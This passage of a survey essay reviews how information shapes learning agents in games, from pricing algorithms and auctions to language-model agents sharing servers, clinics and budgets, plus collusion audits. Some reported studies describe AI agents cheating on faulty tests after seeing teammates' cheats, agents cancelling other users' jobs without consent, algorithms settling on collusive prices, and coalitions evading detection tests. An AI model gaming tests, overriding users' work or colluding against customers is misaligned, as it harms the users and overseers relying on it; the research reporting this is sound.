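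With the low multiplier, contributions drifted from nearly random amounts towards zero in every condition, at similar speeds. With the high multiplier, subjects learned less well. Some came to contribute everything and others never did, and convergence was slowest in the black box. In the 2013 version of *Learning in a Black Box*, Nax and colleagues reported that convergence was about equally fast with no information and with full information. The 2016 results support this only for the low multiplier.

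The high multiplier may be harder because changes in other people's contributions move a subject's payoff more. Contributing ten more coins changes a subject's own payoff by six coins in both games, lowering it with the low multiplier and raising it with the high one. But if the other three together contribute 30 more coins, the subject's payoff rises by 12 coins with the low multiplier and by 48 with the high one. A person who sees only payoffs therefore has to detect an effect of the same size under four times as much noise. Nax and colleagues also suggest that variable payoffs may have slowed learning.

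In the black-box condition, subjects searched much as the trial-and-error rule prescribes. They kept their contribution 23 per cent of the time after their payoff fell and 33 per cent of the time otherwise. When they changed it, they moved by an average of 11.4 coins after their payoff fell and 9.2 otherwise. After trying a new contribution, they returned to the old one in 21 per cent of cases if their payoff had dropped and in 8 per cent if it had not. Broadly the same patterns appeared when subjects knew the rules and saw everyone's contributions, so some people apparently still searched by payoff when they could have calculated the answer.

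The experiment can't show which piece of information mattered, because it gave subjects the rules and the others' contributions together. It is also weak evidence about games in which the best action depends on what others do, because here a subject's best action is the same whatever the others contribute.

### Pricing algorithms

*The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023) compared payoff-only and full feedback in a simulated market. Two firms sell the same product, which costs 2 to make. Customers pay up to 10 and buy from the cheaper firm, and the firms split the market equally if their prices match. The equilibrium price is 2.03 or 2.13, just above cost.

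Each firm's algorithm stores a profit estimate for each of 100 prices. It always charges the price with the highest estimate, then moves that estimate 10 per cent of the way towards the profit it received. The initial estimates are random numbers between 10 and 20, higher than any possible profit, so the algorithm tries many prices before it settles. Under full feedback, the algorithm also calculates what every other price would have earned against the rival's actual price, and updates all 100 estimates.

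The table gives the results of 1,000 runs for each number of firms.

| Firms | Median final price, payoff-only | Median final price, full feedback | Payoff-only runs that ended above equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.39 | 2.13 | 100% |
| 3 | 2.84 | 2.13 | 71.5% |
| 4 | 2.13 | 2.13 | 19.9% |
| 5 | 2.03 | 2.03 | 12.1% |
| 10 | 2.03 | 2.03 | 0.1% |

With two firms, full feedback also led to stable prices much sooner, after about 115 rounds instead of 4,550.

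Payoff-only learners get stuck because their profit estimates go out of date. Suppose both firms charge 8, so each earns 3. A firm that charged 7.9 would win the whole market and earn 5.9. Under full feedback, its estimate for 7.9 rises above 3 within a few rounds, and it cuts its price. Under payoff-only feedback, the estimate for 7.9 dates from earlier rounds, when the rival may have been cheaper and the firm sold nothing. If that estimate is below 3, the firm never tries 7.9 again, and both stay at 8. Neither firm is threatening or punishing the other, since these algorithms take only the current round's profit into account.

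Letting the algorithms try random prices helps only partly. In the version with the most random choices, the algorithms were still picking a random price 40 per cent of the time after 10,000 rounds. Once Asker and colleagues switched off the random choices, the median price settled at 4.15, about twice the equilibrium price.

A little economic knowledge worked better than experiments. Asker and colleagues gave the payoff-only algorithm one fact, that a firm never sells more by raising its price. A firm that sells nothing at a price of 5 can infer that it would also have sold nothing at 6 or 7, and lower its estimates for all three prices at once. All 100 runs ended with prices between 2.03 and 3.84, although the firms still did not see each other's prices.

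When the algorithms value future profits, full feedback lowers prices, but not to the single-round equilibrium. In another version, each round's profit counts 95% as much as the previous round's, and each firm can make its price depend on both firms' last prices. The median price was 10, the monopoly price, with payoff-only updates and 6.25 with full feedback. The highest equilibrium price of a single round was 2.51. Full feedback includes what a lower price would have earned this round but not how the rival would have responded in later rounds, so an algorithm's estimates of those later profits may never be corrected.

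In these simulations, every firm runs the same algorithm. The patient payoff-only algorithms needed about four million rounds to settle, which would take nearly four years at one price change every 30 seconds. A firm would probably train its algorithm in a simulation first, but its real rivals might be quite unlike the simulated ones.

Sellers may also lack information about demand. *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) varies what learning algorithms are told about random shifts in demand. The sellers' profits depend on the disclosure rule and on how much they value future profits.

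### Auctions that reveal the lowest winning bid

*Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) reports a similar effect among bidders. Two Q-learning algorithms compete in a million auctions for an item worth 1 to each, and may bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The higher bidder wins and pays its own bid, as in many online advertising auctions. Q-learning estimates the value of each bid, including later profits.

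When bidders learned only whether they had won, the seller's average revenue was 0.24. When they also learned the lowest bid that would have won, they could work out what every bid would have earned, and most runs ended with bids near 0.90. That is an equilibrium of a single auction, because a bidder that raised its bid to 0.95 would win twice as often but earn half as much per win, so it would gain nothing.

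Banchio and Skrzypacz attribute the low bids to outdated estimates. Suppose two algorithms value the item at 1 and both bid 0.3, so each wins half the time and earns 0.35 on average. One tries 0.4 and wins every auction, and the other eventually follows. Each now earns 0.30. Both still have the estimate for 0.3 from when they both bid it, so they tend to drift back down. If an algorithm is told the lowest winning bid, it can calculate that 0.3 would now lose every time. It then lowers its estimate for 0.3 and does not tend to return to that bid.

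The size of the effect depends on the algorithm, because disclosure has less to correct when bids are not low to begin with. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) finds that the low bids depend on how the experimenters set the Q-learners' value estimates, and that bids rise significantly when a Q-learner meets a bidder that uses a different algorithm, Exp3. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) finds that simple Q-learners produce almost the same revenue in first-price auctions as in auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid. Banchio and Skrzypacz had found revenue of 0.24 in the first type and 0.95 in the second.

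Google began giving bidders this information in 2019, when it changed its display advertising auctions so that winners pay their own bids. The simulations suggest a reason a seller would want to share it, but they don't measure what happened to Google's revenue.

### Language models that choose routes

A language model receives a text that describes the game and its history, and it replies with an action. It has no fixed learning rule to inspect. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025) tested whether the content and form of that text affect the model's behavior by having 18 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o choose routes through a road network for 40 rounds.

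In one game, 18 drivers choose between two routes, each costing 210 plus 10 for every driver on it. At equilibrium, nine drivers take each route and everyone pays 300. A second game adds a free bridge between the routes, which lets a driver use the congested part of both and avoid the two fixed charges of 210. Taking the bridge always saves a driver at least 30, because each congested part costs at most 180. But if all 18 take it, each pays 360, so the added road makes everyone worse off. Economists call this effect Braess's paradox.

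Goodyear and colleagues varied three things in the text:

- Agents saw either their own past routes or also how many drivers had taken each route.
- They saw either the payoff they had received or their regret, here meaning how much more the best route would have earned in that round.
- They saw either the full transcript of their earlier messages and answers or a short summary of past rounds.

The table shows the average number of agents on the bridge. The equilibrium number is 18.

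| History and feedback | Saw everyone's routes | Saw only their own routes |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript, payoffs | 4.7 | 8.3 |
| Full transcript, regret | 9.9 | 17.5 |
| Summary, payoffs | 10.9 | 15.9 |
| Summary, regret | 17.4 | 17.7 |

Seeing the others' routes reduced equilibrium play in all four comparisons, and seeing regret increased it in all four. The best configuration came closer to equilibrium than two standard learning algorithms and the human subjects in an earlier experiment, of whom 14.8 took the bridge on average. The algorithms ended up at 13.8 with payoff-only feedback and 13.9 with full feedback, so the extra feedback made little difference to them within 40 rounds.

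In the game without the bridge, the agents averaged about nine per route in almost every condition, but the split varied widely from round to round. In a typical round, only about 15 per cent of agents with full transcripts were on the less crowded route, compared with about 40 per cent of those with summaries. Goodyear and colleagues noticed from the agents' written reasoning that those with full transcripts often considered only the previous round. If many agents leave the route that was crowded in the last round, they crowd the other one, just as the two firms with opposite standards kept swapping places.

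The agents who saw everyone's routes often reasoned about what others would do next and drew the wrong conclusion or ignored their own prediction. This is only an impression from reading transcripts, but it is plausible because, with the bridge, the best route is the same whatever the others choose, so the extra numbers could only distract the agents.

Chanwoo Park and colleagues asked in 2024 whether language models have low regret when they play repeated games. In these experiments, the answer depended on the text the models were given. Without the bridge, average regret was four to five times as high with full transcripts as with summaries. With both the bridge and summaries, it was close to zero. Regret here compares each choice with the best one in the same round, which is a stricter test than the comparison with a fixed action used in most theorems.

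GPT-4o is old by late-2026 standards, and the experiment used only one kind of network. A model that reasons at length before answering might make better use of other agents' choices.

### Language models that can see one another

Experiments with newer models find that visibility can help agents cooperate, which moves them away from the single-round equilibrium. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one game, which has the same form as the earlier market with three firms, two agents each choose a quantity and earn that quantity times (15 − the total). In equilibrium, each chooses 5 and earns 25, but if both chose 3.75, each would earn about 28.

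When the prompt told the agents to maximise only the current round's payoff, they settled at the equilibrium. When it asked for the highest total over several rounds and gave them context that encouraged cooperation, they moved away from it. In one run, both started at 5. Agent 1 cut its quantity to 4 in the second round, agent 2 followed, and by the fifth round both were at 3.75. When the experimenters made agent 2 raise its quantity, agent 1 responded by raising its own, then returned to 3.75 after agent 2 lowered its quantity again.

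Groups of more than two agents cooperated when they could see each agent's action. When they saw only the total, they acted "somewhat erratically" and did not approach the cooperative outcome, even though the total is all an agent needs to calculate its best reply. Yao and colleagues conclude that the models use individual actions to judge fairness, which they can't do from a total.

The agents who saw individual actions also knew how many opponents they had, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing those actions. At least one of the prompts for cooperation suggested bidding low as a signal and punishing an opponent that exploited it, so the models didn't arrive at cooperation unaided. Yao and colleagues also give no figures for the condition with totals.

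Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, gave agents less encouragement. Their sellers were copies of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, and each saw its own price, sales and profit, but not the demand function. Two sellers with long time horizons and equal access to past prices charged about 22 per cent more than the competitive price. When one of them had less access to its rival's past prices, the gap fell to 7 per cent.

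Keppo and colleagues draw their explanation from the theory of repeated games. Sellers can keep prices high if each expects a price cut to trigger a price war, but a seller that cannot reliably detect a price cut cannot credibly threaten to respond to one. The experiment gave only one of the two sellers less information, so it doesn't show what happens when both have less. Keppo and colleagues repeated their main comparisons with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and found the same pattern.

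### Does more information bring play closer to equilibrium?

In principle, extra private information cannot hurt an agent, because the agent can ignore it. Full feedback, which tells agents what their other actions would have earned, also speeds up learning in theory, and the pricing and auction experiments show very large gains from it. Agents with full feedback in those experiments moved towards the equilibrium of a single round, as did GPT-4o when it saw its regret in the game with the bridge.

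The opposing argument is that real agents do not ignore what they see, and that information also changes how other agents behave. GPT-4o did worse when it saw everyone's routes. In the public-goods game, some subjects kept searching by payoff even though they knew the rules. When all agents can see one another's actions, each can make its behaviour depend on what the others did, which creates new strategies and new equilibria.

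Suppose the two patient firms in Asker and colleagues' study both charge 10, so each earns 4 a round. Each round is worth 0.95 times the one before, so a firm's profits are worth 80 in total. A firm that undercuts once earns nearly 8 in that round, but if the other then charges the competitive price forever, its later profits are worth less than 5. Neither firm gains by undercutting, so charging 10 and threatening a price war is a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The threat only works if firms notice undercutting, which is easier when they can see each other's prices.

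The same high prices can therefore be an equilibrium under one definition and far from equilibrium under another. This matters especially for language models. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proves that agents that infer each other's strategies and plan ahead will eventually play a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Under further assumptions, this holds even when each agent sees only its own noisy payoffs. But the theorem does not determine which equilibrium they reach, and it could be one with monopoly prices. According to the paper, agents that only predict the next move and respond to it should not be expected to reach equilibria that depend on threats or promises.

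### Who gains from equilibrium?

The table compares the single-round equilibrium in these games with a cooperative alternative.

| Game | Each agent at equilibrium | Each agent if all cooperate | Effect on outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods, multiplier 1.6 | 40 coins | 64 coins | None |
| Public goods, multiplier 6.4 | 256 coins | 256 coins | None |
| Routes with a bridge | 40 points | 100 points if nobody takes the bridge | None |
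| Two firms setting prices | 0.07 | 4 | Customers pay 2.13 at equilibrium and 10 otherwise |
| Two bidders in an auction | 0.05 | 0.475 | The seller receives 0.90 at equilibrium and 0.05 otherwise |

Equilibrium is usually the worse outcome for the agents here, and information that brought the GPT-4o agents closer to it also tended to raise their travel costs. Each agent was right to take the bridge, given what the others did, but the group's travel costs would have been lower if its members had mistakenly avoided it. A designer who owns all 18 agents should prefer that they avoid the bridge and should not count equilibrium play as success.

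The argument for equilibrium is strongest when the agents' gain is somebody else's loss. In the pricing model, every customer buys one unit at any price up to 10, so customers lose exactly what firms gain by raising prices. In markets where some people stop buying when prices rise, customers lose more than firms gain. A regulator or an auctioneer wants competitive play and needs to know what information will produce it.

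More information can make agents compete harder or less hard, depending on how they use it. Banchio and Skrzypacz increase competition by telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won, while Keppo and colleagues find that agents compete harder when one of them sees less of its rival's past. Both results can hold because the lowest bid that would have won lets a bidder work out what its other bids would have earned, but also reveals the rival's bid. The bidders in Banchio and Skrzypacz's experiments had no record of past bids, so they could use the information only for the first purpose. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that bidders might switch to algorithms that remember recent bids, and that disclosure could then help them take turns winning at low prices.

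## What can AI systems run by different owners expect to know about one another?

In most experiments so far, one group of researchers set up all the agents, started them at the same moment and gave them similar instructions. But when different companies' agents use the same auctions, servers, software repositories or booking calendars, each company decides separately which model to run, what to tell it and what to reveal about it.

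### Where the theory's assumptions break

| The theory often assumes | In deployment | Methods that fail | Methods that still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone knows everyone's payoffs | Owners keep their objectives private and may misstate them | Computing an equilibrium from reports; tuning a rule to the game | Uncoupled and payoff-only rules; prices |
| All agents run the same rule | Owners choose different models and change them | Regret testing, trial and error, one-bit methods | Low-regret rules, as protection for the agent that uses them |
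| The same agents stay throughout | Agents join, leave and receive updates | Methods that explore once and then commit | Rules that keep adjusting |
| Agents see one another's actions | Owners hide many actions | Fictitious play, the two-round search, tests of a model of the opponent | Payoff-only rules, which need more rounds |
| Information is current | Reports arrive late | Immediate best replies, which can alternate forever | Rules under which only some agents switch at once |
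| Exploration is free | A random price or booking costs somebody money | Random search, including the exploration phases of one-bit methods | Regret rules with full feedback; payoff-only rules that explore rarely and learn slowly |

Low-regret rules do best in this comparison, because an agent can keep its regret low whatever the others do, even if it sees only its own payoffs.

An agent with this guarantee can still earn much less than its rival. In the earlier market where two firms choose high or low output, suppose one owner programs its agent to always produce high. The other firm's low-regret agent will learn to produce low, earning 0.2 a round while its rival earns 0.7. The learning agent has no regret, since high output would have earned it 0, but its owner may wish its own agent had been the one programmed to always produce high. If both owners program their agents that way, both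 firms earn nothing.

### When shared information arrives late

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave each language-model agent in a group of 16 one job to complete on either of two simulated servers. Server A could process six jobs a round and server B two. In one version, agents running OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna saw how many requests each server had received in the previous round. In each of the 12 groups, all 16 agents chose A, the ten that A rejected moved to B, and the eight that still had jobs went back to A. When the researchers hid the counts, rejected agents mostly tried A again and groups finished sooner.

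The same counts helped when server A failed and later recovered. The official status report was two rounds old, so it still listed A as unavailable. In one setting, agents running Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 74 per cent of deadlines without the counts and 20 per cent with them, because a successful request showed that A was working again.

The researchers then showed nine remaining agents a record of one such success. When the instructions also explained how A could recover, all nine Haiku agents chose A in every run. A could complete only six jobs, whereas seven agents at A and two at B would have completed eight. Nine agents at A is not an equilibrium either, because each had a two-thirds chance of success and would have been certain to succeed if it alone had moved to B.

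Identical agents with identical information have trouble dividing themselves between two servers. Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a number without saying how to use it. When the numbers were distinct rather than identical, agents running GPT-6.1 Sol or Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite spread across the servers and completed more jobs. The numbers contained no information about the servers, but they gave the agents a way to act differently from one another.

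### One agent for everyone, or one each

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares two ways of serving people who share a scarce resource. In one, a single agent handles every user's request. In the other, each user has a separate agent, and the agents can message one another. The study covers 77 scenarios in four settings and up to five models, usually with 20 runs per scenario and arrangement. The table shows results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the settings.

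| Setting | Measure | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers share a budget of computing tokens | Share of the best achievable value | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers need fixes merged before a release | Share of the best achievable value | 92% | 81% |
| Urgent patients call a full clinic, and each patient's facts arrive over several calls | Patient booked in time and the displaced patient rebooked | 84.6% | 70.2% |

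In the fourth setting, a group orders food or books a trip together, and one member makes a special request, such as having only a side dish. The shared agent honoured the request about twice as often as separate agents did.

Some of these failures came from timing. In the group orders, other agents almost always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had received it before ordering in only 47 to 67 per cent of runs. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a rule that blocked checkout until the ordering agent had read its messages. With the rule, Opus 5 agents honoured the request in 73 per cent of these cases, compared with 46 per cent in reruns without it.

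Better information would not have prevented every failure. When Opus 5 agents failed to book clinic patients in the setting where facts were scattered, the acting agent already had all the facts in 57 per cent of cases. In the token-budget setting, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66 per cent in groups of four to 10 per cent in groups of 16. Agents running GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

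Separate agents can also do better than a shared one. After Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic agents to book urgent patients the same day, act on what they heard from other callers and finish booking before ending a call, Opus 5 agents succeeded in 95 per cent of cases. The shared agent succeeded in 84 per cent, though without the extra instructions. It also had the advantage that every user told it the truth about what they needed, which competing owners might not do.

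Agents run by the same operator do not always use the information they can see. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single Claude agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. Their main task was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety target of catching 95 per cent of cases and a cost target that made this impossible, so the agents had to choose a compromise. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent.

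The next table shows how much several changes raised the share of cases caught, compared with the unmodified team, after adjusting for differences between models.

| Arrangement | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Single agent instead of a team | 24 |
| Team with a group chat | 13, not statistically significant |
| Team whose manager writes a safety document | 15 |
| Team with one programmer responsible for overall safety | 26 |
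| Team with both the document and the safety lead | 32 |

Agents in the unmodified team tested the finished software less often and were less likely to fix the harm they found. These behaviours statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap between the team and the single agent. The manager therefore helped most by putting someone in charge, though the safety document also helped by making the programmers more cautious. On a second task, a news recommender, the gaps were much smaller, at 3 to 17 points. All the agents shared one goal, so the study cannot show whether rival owners would accept a safety lead.

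Seeing others' actions can also teach agents to misbehave. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems that included a faulty test, which agents could pass only by cheating. In teams with a shared record of past work, 94 per cent of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat then cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected nearly all the cheats that agents could see, 34 per cent still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. But warnings from honest agents cut the share of cheaters after three rounds from 30 to 12 per cent, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first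 cheat in most of the experiments, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

### Who should stand between the agents?

The 2025 report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, distinguishes miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and lists information asymmetries among the factors that raise the risk of these failures. Agents miscoordinate when they fail to act together despite compatible aims, and they collude when they cooperate in ways that harm others. Information that prevents miscoordination can make collusion easier, so what agents should know about one another depends partly on who would be harmed by their success.

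Without a coordinator, owners disclose nothing and don't need to trust anyone. But in the token-budget setting, Opus 5 agents that could not exchange messages reached only 7 per cent of the best achievable value. In the clinic, where all agents could read the same patient notes and calendar, Opus 5 agents did better without direct messages (81 per cent) than with them (70 per cent). A good shared record may therefore be more useful than direct messages.

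A platform that sees agents' actions can improve outcomes without knowing anyone's goals. For example, it could require agents to read their messages before they commit, or pay them to move to a better equilibrium. But platforms have their own interests, and software that handles several competitors' data can help them collude. In 2024 the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, which sells rent-setting software, and alleged that landlords used the software to share sensitive information and align their rents.

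A neutral coordinator that receives only one bit from each agent learns much less about the owners. But the owners must agree on a schedule, accept a period of random play and trust one another's bits, which a selfish owner can manipulate. This arrangement is most realistic for a small group under contract, where mistakes do little harm. Handing out distinct numbers, as Ezaki and colleagues did, requires even less coordination, because the coordinator doesn't need to receive anything.

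Having one operator run all the agents has the strongest experimental support when users have compatible goals. It also requires the most trust, because the operator learns every user's goals and can favour some users over others. Users then have a reason to exaggerate their needs. If the users are competing sellers, an agent that sets all their prices to maximise their joint profit acts as a cartel.

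### What an outside overseer can infer

A regulator cannot see inside every owner's system, but it can check whether a firm's behaviour makes sense for a firm that is competing. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose an audit that uses only one firm's own records:

1. In each round, the firm records the price it charged, the quantity it sold and the probability its algorithm gave to every possible price.
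2. The auditor estimates what each price would have sold. As in payoff-only regret matching, it gives more weight to sales at prices that the firm rarely charged.
3. It calculates the firm's swap regret for every production cost in a plausible range and keeps the lowest result.
4. It adds a margin for sampling error. The firm passes if the total is at most twice the target level of regret.

In the earlier example of two firms stuck at a price of 8 for a product that costs 2 to make, each has a regret of 2.9 a round for not charging 7.9. An auditor who knows only that the cost lies between 1 and 3 uses the value most favourable to the firms, 3, and still finds a regret of 2.4. But if the auditor considers costs of up to 7.8 plausible, the auditor's estimate drops to zero, because a firm with that cost would gain nothing by undercutting. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic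 Collusion, Refined*, found the same weakness with simulated learning algorithms. They conclude that a regulator must sometimes investigate what costs are reasonable in the industry.

The audit uses swap regret because external regret misses some high prices. In an example from the 2024 paper, seller 1's cost is 0.1, seller 2's is 0.2, and seller 1 can recognise customers who value both products at 0.5 or less. Seller 1 charges them 0.3 and everyone else 0.66, which is also seller 2's price. Seller 1 averages about 0.178 per customer, slightly more than it would have earned with any single price, so its external regret is not positive. Its swap regret is positive because it would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66.

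Standard algorithms with low external regret may still behave well in practice. In simulations in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026), two of them converged to the competitive price, although the paper also constructs a coarse correlated equilibrium with high prices. The 2025 paper by Hartline, Wang and Zhang shows that an opponent can make a large family of such algorithms set high prices while keeping its own external regret low. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) therefore proposes that regulators require pricing algorithms to have vanishing swap regret.

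The audit applies a single-round standard, so the patient firms that kept prices at 10 by threatening a price war would fail it. Hartline, Long and Zhang regard such repeated-game equilibria as collusive.

The audit's main practical problem is the amount of data it needs. Suppose a firm has five possible prices and charges each at least 2 per cent of the time, which it can ensure by choosing at random in a tenth of all rounds. For a margin of error of a tenth of the highest price and 95 per cent confidence, the 2024 formula requires about 90 million rounds, or about 85 years at one price every 30 seconds. This is a worst-case bound, and the 2025 paper removes the need to try every price. For a price the firm never charged, the auditor assumes the sales, among those consistent with the data, that make the firm look worst. For example, if demand never rises with price, a firm that sold an average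 of 0.6 units at a price of 7 would have sold at most 0.6 at 7.5.

Some algorithms don't produce explicit probabilities for each price. The 2025 paper suggests using how often the algorithm chose each price over a short period instead, which works if the algorithm changes slowly. A language model that reacts to each new message may change too quickly for this.

A platform that designs the games itself can also find out which agents are secretly working together. In Xu, Ling and Fang (2023), *Learning Coalition Structures with Games*, members of a coalition maximise the sum of their payoffs. The platform proposes a default action for each agent and sees only one bit, whether anyone deviates. To test two agents, it gives them this game with "defect" as the default:

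| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two independent agents both stay with the default of defecting, because (defect, defect) is a Nash equilibrium. If they form a coalition, they switch to cooperating, which raises their total payoff from 2 to 6.

With 100 agents, testing every pair would take 4,950 games. The platform can instead have agent 1 play this game with many others at once and add up the payoffs. If nobody deviates, agent 1 has no partner in the group. Otherwise, the platform halves the group and repeats the test until it finds a partner. This finds all the coalitions among 100 agents in at most about 960 games. There are about 5 × 10¹¹⁵ ways to divide 100 agents into coalitions, so any method that gets one bit per game needs at least 385 games in the worst case. *Deviate or Not*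 (Xu, Feng and Fang, 2025) shows that about nine rounds are enough if the platform also sees which agents would deviate.

Real platforms can rarely set payoffs however they like. In auctions where the platform can set only each bidder's minimum price, the 2023 method needs roughly 2,800 auctions for 100 agents. A coalition that recognised the test could also keep playing the default and accept a lower payoff to remain hidden. The test would miss independent pricing algorithms that have learned to keep prices high without sharing profits, and it could wrongly flag two language models as a coalition when their separate owners had told them to cooperate.

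### What agents could prove about themselves

Engineers are developing ways for agents to prove facts about themselves, but competing standards are still emerging. *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (2026), by Fraser Edwards, the head of an identity company, describes rival protocols for communication, access to tools, payments and identity. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a draft concept paper on agent identity, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues). The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

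| What another agent could check | Where the idea appears | How it could help a learner |
|---|---|---|
| Which internet domain an agent belongs to, and whether its registration is current | Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, a draft specification | Recognise the same agent when it returns |
| Whom the agent acts for and with what authority | *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) | Know whose promise an agreement is |
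| Its underlying model, its tools and its current workload | *AgentDID* (2026) | Discard old estimates when the model changes |

None of these proposals would reveal an agent's payoff function. An owner could attach a signed statement of its goals, but the signature would prove only who made the statement. An identity credential also does not show how reliably an agent behaves, so *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* proposes a separate record of reliability.

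Even a simple registry could give agents the index numbers that, by Babichenko's theorem, let agents that learn only from their own payoffs settle permanently at a pure equilibrium in almost all games. But one owner might register many agents, and *SoK* (2026), a survey of payments between agents, points out that a system can authenticate a key or an account without knowing who is responsible for it.

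Better identification also has drawbacks. It could help sellers keep prices high by making it easier to punish a rival that cuts prices. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks what identification means for the people the agents act for. An agent that proves whom it works for at every booking or purchase could leave every business it deals with a record of that person's activities.
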